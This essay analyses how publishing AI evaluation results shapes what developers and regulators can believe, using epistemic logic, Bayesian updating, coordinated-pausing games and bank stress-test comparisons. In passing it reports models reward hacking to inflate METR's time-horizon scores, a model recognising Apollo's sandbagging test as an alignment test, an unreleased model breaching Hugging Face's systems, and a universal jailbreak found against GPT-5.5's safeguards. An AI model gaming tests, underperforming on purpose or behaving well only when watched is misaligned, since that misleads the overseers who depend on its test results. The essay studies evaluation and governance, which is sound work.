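# How publishing evaluation results changes what developers and regulators can believe about an AI model

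## What publication adds to a test result

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, evaluate them before release. Some evaluations check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others check conduct, such as how the model answers a person in distress. The developer publishes many of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Outside groups test the same models, including METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers; and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

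A regulator may have to decide whether to permit a model's release, and a rival developer wants to know how strong the model is and what the regulator will do about it. When a test result is published, each of these readers learns the result and also learns that the others know it. A private email from the testers would give a reader only the result. Because the extra knowledge is about other people rather than the model, it has to be analyzed separately. Probability theory covers how far a result should change anyone's mind about the model, while epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, covers who knows what about whom.

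### Evaluations, configurations and passes

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations for outside testers, defines an evaluation as a single test or measurement. It uses "assessment" for a broader judgement about whether the evidence, which may include documents and interviews as well as test results, supports a claim. Its glossary also defines "configuration" as the exact system and conditions tested, which includes more than the model's name.

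Much of the configuration is the harness, the software around a model during a test, which supplies tools, memory and instructions. A harness that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. Results also depend on the budget of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI let models attack simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at 100 million. Readers therefore need to know the harness and the budget before they can check a claim such as "Model M scored 40%".

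A model passes a test when its result falls on the side of the threshold that the test's designers consider acceptable. It passes a test of conduct by doing the right thing often enough, but it passes a test of a dangerous capability by doing badly, meaning that the testers did not see the capability.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who study how AI affects its users, asks test designers to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail. It also asks them to count as failures both answers that harm the user and refusals of requests that the model should have met. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 100 distinct items for tests made of long conversations and at least 1,000 for tests with single questions. The number of items matters most when a score is near the pass threshold. If a model handles 95% of 100 items correctly, the sampling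 error is about four percentage points either way, so the model may well have passed a 94% threshold by chance. With 1,000 items, the error is a little over one point.

A pass/fail result also leaves out how severe each failure is. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to binary pass/fail rates. Two models with the same rate may differ greatly if one fails by giving mildly rude answers and the other by giving instructions for poisoning someone. The paper also objects that benchmark authors treat these rates as calibrated probabilities. Behaving well on 98% of test items does not mean that a model has a 98% chance of being safe.

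### Three claims behind one pass

Suppose a model M passes a test T. A reader might come away believing any of the following.

- **The result claim:** M passed test T on date D in configuration C.
- **The property claim:** M has the property that T's designers set out to measure.
- **The deployment claim:** M is safe to deploy.

The result claim describes how a model performed on a particular date in a particular configuration, so later events can't make it false, and anyone with the logs can check it. But the result also depends on the scoring rule. According to OpenAI, METR's test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 first gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours (the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a set success rate). Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the work. Without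 those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. If a regulator had set a threshold of ten hours, the scoring rule would have determined whether the model passed.

Inferring a property of a model from a test result requires an argument about the test. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) compares naming the capital of Laos unaided with choosing it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test geography, but they provide different kinds of evidence about what a person knows. She also gives an example from biosecurity, where some tests ask a model to find errors that the testers planted in published laboratory protocols. Success there is not direct evidence that the model can help somebody whose own experiment has gone wrong, though the two skills may overlap. In her view, a test can be well designed, well run and informative, and still leave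 the broader claim open.

Developers sometimes publish test results but explain very little of how they got from those results to their conclusions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines reports on 2025 models. Google DeepMind stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It mentioned open-ended testing for them, but the biological results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, with no comparison to human performance. According to the post, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on most of the biological tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it still thought the model lacked the dangerous capability. Readers could see the scores, but they had to work out for themselves how the scores supported the conclusion or take it on trust.

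Reports can also do this well, which often leaves the reader less sure. Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform, by suggesting to it that high scores might block its deployment. The model scored between 99.6% and 100% on the test variants that OpenAI lists. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it recognised an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison condition. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason. The result claim still holds, but the property claim (that this model does not sandbag) is weaker than the score alone would suggest.

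A developer can partly measure how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls the company's tests proxies, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. It reports a study of models that reason a good deal about what a test is checking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one might expect if they were behaving well for the test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The scores were therefore of some use for ranking models, but the absolute rates in tests did not match those in real use.

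The deployment claim is even further from the test result. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, "we mean that it scored better on a set of evals ...". A safety claim is then only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Anthropic argues that a safety evaluation should go beyond measuring ability and capture the model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe the harm would be.

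A model that declines every question about suicide, for example, gets a perfect score if the metric is refusals. But as Ryan quotes the post in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". The test accurately measured how often the model refuses, but its designers chose the wrong property to measure.

A conversation can be harmful even when each message looks harmless alone. Business Standard's account of the post describes a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. To catch such cases, Anthropic simulates the whole conversation and fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point. This rule can lower scores considerably even if the user never escalates. If a model responds inappropriately to 2% of single messages,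 and its failures are independent, it will get through ten messages without a failure about 82% of the time. The same model would therefore score 98% on a single-message test and about 82% on a ten-message test. Real users push harder as they go, so the 82% figure is probably still too high.

The system tested may also differ from the one on sale. Ryan notes that Anthropic runs some evaluations with its standard safeguards switched off to see how the model behaves without them. A failure in that configuration doesn't establish whether the finished product, with filters and monitoring, is dangerous. The company's wellbeing guidance similarly warns researchers not to assess the risk of a consumer chatbot by testing through the programming interface that software developers use.

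Developers accept, at least officially, that test scores alone don't show a model is fit to deploy. OpenAI says that its decisions combine test results with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. Readers outside the company see only part of this evidence, often mainly the published passing result.

### How a public announcement works

Of the three claims, publication can turn only the result claim into common knowledge. A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact. It has common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end.

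Epistemic logic, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), represents knowledge with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be. Someone knows a statement if it is true in every world they cannot rule out.

Take a developer who has just tested M, and a rival and a regulator who have not heard the result. Two worlds are enough. A line joins two worlds for anyone who cannot tell them apart:

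```
Before:   [ M passed ] ---- rival, regulator ---- [ M failed ]

After:    [ M passed ]
```

Suppose M passed, but the developer has not published the result. The rival and the regulator do not know that M passed, because they cannot rule out that it failed. They do know that the developer knows the result, because the developer would know it whether M had passed or failed.

Now the developer announces "M passed" in front of everyone. Public announcement logic, which Jan Plaza introduced in 1989, models this by deleting every world in which the statement is false and leaving everything else unchanged. This removes the right-hand world. M passed in the only world left, so everybody knows that M passed. "Everybody knows that M passed" is then also true in every remaining world, so everybody knows that too, and the same step repeats indefinitely without any further deletion.

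The formula [!φ]ψ means "after a truthful public announcement of φ, ψ holds". It is true in a world if φ is false there, or if ψ is true there after every world where φ is false is removed. For a plain fact p such as "M passed", the formula [!p]Cp is true in every such model, where Cp means "p is common knowledge".

Suppose instead that the developer writes privately, and only if M passed. It may then write to the rival, the regulator, both or neither. This gives five possible worlds, one in which M failed and four in which it passed. The rival and the regulator can't see whether the other got a letter.

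| World | Result | Letter goes to | Worlds the rival cannot rule out | Worlds the regulator cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed | nobody | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | passed | nobody | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | passed | rival only | 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | passed | regulator only | 1, 2, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | passed | both | 3, 5 | 4, 5 |

If world 5 is the real one, both the rival and the regulator have their letters. The rival can rule out every world except 3 and 5, and M passed in both, so the rival knows that M passed. The regulator knows it by the same reasoning, which makes it mutual knowledge. But as far as the rival can tell, the real world might be world 3, where the regulator has no letter and cannot rule out world 1, in which M failed. So the rival does not know that the regulator knows, and likewise the regulator does not know that the rival knows.

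A statement is common knowledge if it is true in every world reachable from the real one by any chain of these steps, whichever party's uncertainty each step follows. Here the chain from 5 to 3 to 1 ends in a world where the model fails the test, so it is not common knowledge that the model passed.

A public announcement of "M passed" in this five-world setting deletes world 1. M passed in all four remaining worlds, so every chain ends in a pass, and the result is common knowledge. The parties may still be unsure who received letters, but that no longer affects whether the result is common knowledge.

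Sending more letters would not make the result common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If the developer sends the rival a copy of its letter to the regulator, the rival learns that the regulator knows the result. But the regulator can't tell that the copy was sent, so it does not know that the rival knows this. A further letter could inform the regulator, but the rival would not know that the regulator had received it, and each additional letter would leave a similar gap. A joint meeting makes the result common knowledge at once, because everyone in the room sees everyone else hear it. For three parties who can meet, publication therefore has no logical advantage over a meeting, but it also reaches people the developer could not have listed in advance, including rivals who would never have been invited.

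The upper levels matter when parties must act together, since each may be willing to act only if it expects the others to.

### What has to be true of the announcement

The deletion rule works only when a statement is true, everyone believes it, and everyone hears it and sees that everyone else does too. Published test results meet these conditions to varying degrees.

The rule doesn't work if the statement is false. Deleting the worlds where the statement is false then deletes the real world, and the audience reasons only about worlds it doesn't live in. The logic isn't useful for analyzing lies, because under the definition above every conclusion "holds" after a false announcement.

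If a rival thinks the developer might have announced a pass whatever the outcome, the announcement gives the rival no reason to rule out that model M failed. Publication still makes it common knowledge that the developer says M passed, but each reader has to judge privately how much to trust that claim.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reported that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of an employee, and that METR would publish the results of its own risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this material and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic asks that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

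Under this arrangement, readers no longer have to trust Anthropic about the result, but they do have to trust that METR saw enough to judge it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes such schemes and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly. It also warns that without enough access, resources and influence on real decisions, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much". Apollo sells services in this field, but the logic supports its warning. Having an outsider announce a result helps only as far as readers have reason to believe the outsider, and access is a large part of that reason.

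Publishing a result does not ensure that people see it. A score in the appendix of a long system card is available to everyone, but few people may have read it. A regulator who has found the score cannot assume that others have, so in practice it does not become common knowledge. Headlines reach more people but give less detail.

Reports need this detail because a result becomes common knowledge only if readers also understand it to mean the same thing. Suppose a report gives a score but omits the configuration. One reader assumes that the safeguards were on during the test, and another assumes that they were off. They then believe different things about the model, and only the wording of the report has become common knowledge. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state the claim under test, the model with its harness and safeguards, the budget, and the checks for reward hacking, contamination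 (test questions or answers in the model's training data) and similar hazards. These recommendations are primarily for honest science, but they also specify the claim that the public is supposed to know in common.

### Announcements that make themselves false

A true, trusted announcement that everybody hears doesn't always make its own content common knowledge. For example, when rivals hear "M passed and no rival knows it", they learn that M passed, which makes the sentence false.

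In the earlier picture with two worlds, suppose the real world is the one where M passed. Before the announcement, the sentence is true there because M passed and the rival cannot rule out a fail. It is false in the other world because M failed. When the developer announces the sentence, everyone eliminates the world where M failed. The rival now knows that M passed, so the announcement has made the second half of the sentence false.

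Nobody lied, and the rival learned something. But the rival can never know that the sentence "M passed and I do not know it" is true, because knowing that M passed would make the second half false. Logicians call such sentences Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who puzzled over the oddity of saying "it is raining, but I don't believe it".

Publishing a test result doesn't change plain facts about the test, such as "M passed test T on date D in configuration C." But it can make statements about who knows what false, and safety reports sometimes include such statements. For example, "This safeguard has a hole, and attackers don't know that it exists" stops being true once attackers read it. In UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5, expert testers found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got past the safeguards across all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI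 supplied. Once that finding is published, attackers know that such a pattern exists, but they may still not know how it works if the report leaves out the method. Much of the bargaining over what a safety report should include is about whether to withhold only the method or the attack's existence as well.

### How far a pass should move belief

The logic so far treats a pass as something people either know or don't know. Belief in the property claim comes in degrees, so it calls for Bayes' rule. The rule gives the probability of a claim after some evidence (the posterior) from its probability before (the prior) and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

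Here is a simple case. The numbers are illustrative; they come from no real test and no real regulator.

- Before the test, the probability that M has the safety property is 0.5.
- A model with the property passes 95% of the time.
- A model without the property passes 20% of the time.
- A regulator permits release if the probability that M has the property is at least 0.8.

Imagine 1,000 models like M. Five hundred have the property, and 475 of these pass. Five hundred lack it, and 100 of these pass anyway. Of the 575 models that pass, 475 have the property:

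P(property | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.575 ≈ 0.83

The regulator permits the release. Had M failed, the same method would give 0.025 / 0.425, or about 0.06.

It often helps to work in odds. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the probability of a pass with the property divided by the probability without it, or 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A prior of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, so the odds after a pass are 4.75 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.83. This narrowly clears the regulator's bar of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1.

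Small changes in these numbers would reverse the decision. If models without the property passed 24% of the time instead of 20%, the posterior would drop just below 0.8. A second, more sceptical regulator with a prior of 0.4 would reach only 0.76 on the same evidence and refuse. Both regulators can read the same published result, each knowing that the other has read it, and still disagree about M, because they started with different priors and publication did not change them.

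The same calculation can include readers' trust in the developer. Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance that the developer would report a failed test as a pass. A model with the property would then produce a reported pass 95.5% of the time, and a model without it 28% of the time. The ratio falls to about 3.4 and the posterior to 0.77. If this regulator puts the chance of such a false report above roughly 5%, it should say no. In this example, having a credible outsider announce the result can therefore change the regulator's decision, even though the model is the same.

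Most of the hazards described earlier change one of the two pass rates, and which one depends on the kind of test. In a dangerous-capability test, the safety property is the lack of the capability. A model that has the capability may still pass if it sandbags, refuses the tasks or is run with a poor harness, which raises the 20%. Reward hacking and contamination inflate the capability score, so a harmless model may fail, which lowers the 95%. On a test of good conduct, reward hacking and contamination raise the 20% instead, because a model that has learned to please the grader or has seen the questions can pass without having the property. This analysis also assumes that the developer ran one test and would have announced the result either way. A developer who picks the best of several results breaks that assumption.

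The 0.8 bar also needs a justification, which depends on the deployment claim. Suppose releasing a model with the property brings a benefit B, and releasing one without it does damage L. Release is worthwhile, on average, when the odds that M has the property exceed L / B. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so that bar suits a case where the damage is four times the benefit. If the damage were 99 times the benefit, the bar would be 0.99, and a pass on this test would not come close to meeting it. M's score has no bearing on this ratio. L depends on how severe the failures are, so a pass rate without severities can't settle whether to deploy. The calculation also assumes that safety requires only this one property, which would not be true for a real model.

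The regulator arrives at 0.83 whether it reads about the pass in a sealed letter or in the newspaper. Publication changes what the rival can work out about the regulator. If the result is public, and everyone also knows the regulator's prior, its view of the test and its bar for release, the rival can calculate that the regulator is at 0.83 and will release M. The regulator's probability is then common knowledge, although the property claim is not. If the two instead learn of the pass from separate private letters, the rival has the same evidence about M but cannot predict the release, because for all it knows the regulator got no letter, still puts the chance at 0.5 or lower, and will hold M back.

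## Coordinated pausing: acting together on shared test results

A rival that knows how a regulator reasons can predict the regulator's decision from a published result. Developers might predict one another in the same way, which would matter most if one of them found a dangerous capability and none wanted to be the only company to stop work. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), designed a scheme for this situation at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. It has five steps:

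1. Developers or outside auditors test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause the same kinds of work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds.

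During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and hold back related research. Alaga and Schuett leave open where the thresholds should lie and what makes two models similar. The definition of similarity matters a good deal because a rival with a different architecture could say that its own model is not similar and refuse to pause.

They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who passes on the news and who can enforce the pause.

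| Version | Who runs the tests | How other developers hear of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Published results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
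| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | The regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because nobody can make a developer comply. They think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance of desirability and feasibility, and that the law should eventually require pausing. But voluntary pausing is the only version that depends on publication. It may also be the easiest to reconcile with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. If results are public, each company can decide to pause without discussing it with the others.

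The scheme also gives companies new reasons to cheat. A leading developer might fake a failed test to delay its competitors, and one that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing as a remedy, but they also suggest keeping test questions and parts of the method private so that developers can't train their models to pass. It's hard to do both in public, because an outsider who can't see the test can't easily tell whether a failure was real. An auditor who sees everything could, which is one reason to prefer the mutual auditor.

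### A wrong pass ends every pause

Under voluntary pausing, developers pause after a published failure and resume after a published pass. Wrongly reporting a pass is more dangerous than wrongly reporting a failure, because every developer may resume in response.

On the illustrative test from the previous section, which a model without the safety property passes 20% of the time, a failure leaves the regulator with a probability of about 0.06 that the model has the property. If the developer changes nothing and the model then passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the odds rise by a factor of 4.75 from 1 to 16, which brings the probability to only 0.23. A second pass would bring it to 0.59 and a third to 0.87, so the model needs three passes in a row to exceed the regulator's threshold of 0.8.

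This supports Alaga and Schuett's suggestion that the threshold should be higher for resuming than for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. Repairs can shorten the process. If the developer's account of its repairs convinces the regulator that the chances are even again, one pass is enough to raise the probability to 0.83, though about one in six such passes would still be wrong.

Suppose three developers have paused, and their similar models all still lack the property. If they all resume on the result of one shared test, there is a 20% chance that all three resume wrongly. If each must instead pass its own independent test with the same 20% error rate, the chance that all three resume wrongly falls below 1%, but the chance that at least one does rises to 49%. The shared test is therefore better if a single dangerous model can do most of the damage, while separate tests are better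 if the worst outcome is every developer being wrong at once.

The model that passes must also be the one the developer deploys. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 that outside auditors tested differed from the one OpenAI released. One fix they propose is to compute a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and have the company that supplies the computing power check that the fingerprint matches the deployed model's.

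### An assurance game for two developers

In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate, but only if it expects the others to. Suppose a test has revealed a danger that affects two developers' models, and each developer must pause or continue without knowing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one developer. The other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other pauses | The other continues |
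|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 4 | 0 |
| **Continue** | 3 | 2 |

Two developers each do best if both pause. A developer that pauses alone falls behind and gains little safety, because the other is still building a dangerous model.

Let p be the probability that the other developer pauses. Pausing yields 4p on average, and continuing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. A developer with no idea what the other will do puts p at 1/2. It expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from continuing, so it continues, even though it would prefer that both paused.

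The threshold is harder to reach when there are more rivals. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and a pause works only if all of them join. If each rival gets a private notice and has an independent 90% chance of reading it, believing it and acting on it, the chance that all four pause is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just below the 2/3 the developer needs in order to pause, so it continues. A public announcement helps because the rivals' chances of hearing the news are no longer independent.

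### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that private messages can do much worse than this. His electronic mail game can be adapted to the two developers. Developer A knows whether its test found a danger. If there is no danger, each developer gets at least one point more by continuing than by pausing, whatever the other does. If there is a danger, the table gives the payoffs.

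When A finds a danger, its computer automatically sends a message to B's computer, which acknowledges it. A's computer then acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each developer can see only how many messages its own computer has sent.

Suppose first that B has received nothing. Either there is no danger or A's first message went astray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* puts the prior probability of no danger at 0.51 and of danger at 0.49. With those figures, B should be about 99% sure that there is no danger, so it continues.

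Next, suppose A has found a danger, sent its message and heard nothing back. Either the message got lost, which had a 1% chance of happening, or it arrived and B's acknowledgement got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. So it is slightly more likely than not that B received nothing and will continue. A's estimate of p is therefore below 1/2, well short of 2/3, so A also continues, even though it knows about the danger.

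Now suppose B received the message, acknowledged it and heard nothing more. B's acknowledgement probably got lost, though the odds are only slightly better than even. If it did, A is in the position just described and continues, so B continues too. The same argument applies at every later stage. After a hundred acknowledgements, both developers know of the danger and each knows a great deal about what the other knows, but neither pauses, because no number of acknowledgements gives them common knowledge of the danger.

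It's fair to doubt that any executive would reason like this. The result also depends on the exchange having no fixed last message. A pausing agreement could include a rule that one message is enough. A could then send that message and pause, 99% confident that B would do the same, and B could pause on receiving it. So private notice can work if the developers agree in advance what counts as notice and don't keep asking for further confirmation.

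More meetings won't necessarily solve the problem. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, finds that his conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically. It also holds with more than two players if they meet publicly but never all together. Separate talks between pairs of AI companies might therefore leave each company unsure about the rest.

A mediator makes coordination easier. In *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, with the threshold depending on the payoffs. Suppose an auditor writes to both developers whenever a test reveals a danger, and each letter independently has a chance e of getting lost. A developer who gets the letter puts the chance that the other got it at 1 − e. With the payoffs above,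 both can pause on receipt if e is no more than 1/3. This is a strong argument for the mutual auditor, which could achieve much of what publication does without telling the public.

Unlike the auditor's letters, publication makes the danger common knowledge. Neither developer then has to consider the case where the other received nothing, so the chain of reasoning that kept both of them working can't start.

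### What an announcement leaves unsettled

After the announcement, it is still an equilibrium for both developers to continue. If each expects the other to continue, pausing yields 0 and continuing yields 2, so each is right to continue. Both now know what game they are in, but each also needs a reason to expect the other to pause. Public promises made beforehand, such as "we will pause if any developer publishes a failure on this test", might give them that reason, but only if the developers believe each other.

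In some games, announcing test results won't give developers a reason to pause unless it changes the payoffs. Suppose the payoff for continuing alone is 5, because a developer that keeps working while its rival pauses can take the market. Continuing is then better than pausing whatever the other developer does, by 5 to 4 if the other pauses and by 2 to 0 if it doesn't. A fine of 2 points for continuing alone would restore the original game. But as Alaga and Schuett note, a developer can break its contract and pay the fine, so they suggest tying penalties to revenue.

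OpenAI paused some training in 2026 without much assurance about its rivals. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks in August. The halt came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI presents a pause as a choice made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and at a competitive disadvantage.

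The game can account for this with a higher payoff for pausing alone. If that payoff is 1 instead of 0, perhaps because the pause is short or prevents a scandal, the required p falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If it is more than 2, a developer should pause whatever it expects the others to do. But OpenAI was responding to trouble with its own models. Anthropic delayed a round of training by six weeks and, InfoCom reports, said it had decided to do so independently of any safety incidents. Neither case shows a company stopping because a rival's model failed a test, which the third step of coordinated pausing requires.

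OpenAI has since proposed shared standards, under which companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before their models cross set levels of capability. The company favours defining those levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's internal code. A rival therefore could not tell from those figures whether its own model had crossed the same level.

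### Why a public signal gets extra weight

So far publication has helped developers to coordinate, but it can also lead them to rely too heavily on a weak result. In 2002 the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed a model in which each person wants to estimate some quantity correctly and also to match what the others do. Everyone sees the same public signal about the quantity, and each person also has a private one. The public signal is a better guide to what everyone else will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy warrants.

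Let α be the precision of the public signal (the inverse of its variance), β the precision of each private signal, and r the importance of matching, from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, the weight on the public signal is

α / (α + (1 − r)β)

If matching doesn't matter, r is 0 and the weight is α / (α + β), which is what accuracy alone would justify. When the signals are equally precise, the weight rises from 1/2 when r is 0 to 2/3 when r is 0.5 and 0.83 when r is 0.8.

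A developer deciding whether to resume might see a published pass (the public signal) while its own internal tests (the private signal) still look worrying. If it cares a lot about keeping in step with its rivals, it will give its own tests too little weight. Its rivals will do the same, so if the pass was wrong, they will all err in the same direction.

Morris and Shin found that a more precise public signal can leave the group worse off, but in their model only if matching others' actions matters more than accuracy and private information is at least eight times as precise as the public signal. In laboratory experiments, people also rely on public signals less than the equilibrium predicts, which fits the idea that they reason only a few steps ahead about one another. So a pass from a good public test is probably still worth having. The worry is greatest for a crude public benchmark, because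 a developer may know far more about its own model than the benchmark reveals.

### What happened when regulators published bank stress tests

Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem, and the outcomes are on record. A bank can collapse because its lenders expect each other to pull out, and new investors may stay away for the same reason. In a stress test, supervisors estimate whether a bank would have enough capital to absorb its losses and survive a severe recession.

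In spring 2009 US supervisors tested the country's 19 largest bank holding companies. They published their method in April and each bank's projected losses by type of loan in May. The projected losses totaled about $600 billion over two years. They found that ten banks needed a total of $75 billion more capital, and gave them until November to raise it. The Treasury had already promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough privately. Nine banks had met their targets by the deadline, and GMAC, formerly the financing arm of General Motors, still needed government money to meet its target.

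The promise of capital probably made the test more honest as well as less frightening. Supervisors who can't rescue a weak bank have a reason to pass it, because announcing a failure may start the run they fear. The US supervisors had money to offer, so they could report that more than half of the banks had too little capital.

In July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks and failed seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. By the end of November, Ireland had agreed to an international rescue of €85 billion, much of it needed because of its banks. The test had counted losses only on government bonds that banks held for trading, not on the larger holdings they meant to keep.

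In July 2011 a new European authority tested 90 banks and failed eight, with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably, but governments had to break it up that October. The authority had published thousands of figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's bonds, so readers who distrusted the verdict could assume heavier losses and recalculate the results. Europe then had no common fund that could put capital directly into a failing bank, so support depended on national governments, some of which were in financial trouble themselves.

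More than 90% of the banks passed each European test. If weak banks pass nearly as often as strong ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so publishing it gives readers almost no reason to change their minds. The US result carried more information partly because so many banks fell short. The test doesn't deserve all the credit for the recovery, because the Federal Reserve was also lending heavily and the economy began to grow again that summer. But the three exercises fit the view that a published pass works best when the tester was free to announce failures and somebody could act on them.

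Passing a stress test can make a bank safer, because lenders who trust the result leave their money there, but believing that an AI model can't help build a weapon has no effect on whether it can. A bank's shortfall is a sum of money that somebody can supply by a deadline, whereas a developer may not know how to remove a dangerous capability or how long it would take. Bank supervisors can also legally demand a bank's books. AI has nothing quite like the Treasury's promise, though a government could compensate paused developers or enforce a pause on their rivals, and either would make reporting a failure less damaging to the developer.

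### Company policies that depend on rivals

Two of the leading developers have safety policies that take their rivals' conduct into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Before version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic had committed to bringing its own models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever others did. It now says it changed course because of a collective action problem, in which the least careful companies would set the pace of development if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections. This corresponds to the bottom-left outcome of the assurance game, where the developer that pauses gets 0 and its rival gets 3.

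GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a further argument for the change, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high capability threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Coordinated pausing would weaken that incentive but not remove it, since if a developer reported a failure, its rivals would stop too. The old commitments were also not fully unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the new version, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

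Version 3.0 has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

Anthropic's first commitment applies when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic would therefore need to know about rivals' unreleased models and how fast those rivals are progressing. Published tests of models already on sale reveal little about either. A rival could also prolong the delay by understating its own results. News of a close rival would release Anthropic from the delay, which is also dangerous.

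Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, highly capable models can make strong safety arguments of its own. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does. This condition is hard to establish because it covers every competitor. Suppose there are four, each has published a pass on the illustrative test, and each pass supports a probability of 0.83 that the model has the property. If the cases are independent, the probability that all four models have it is only about 0.47. Anthropic would need much stronger evidence about each competitor, including the reasoning and safeguards behind the score. Embedded evaluators might supply some of it.

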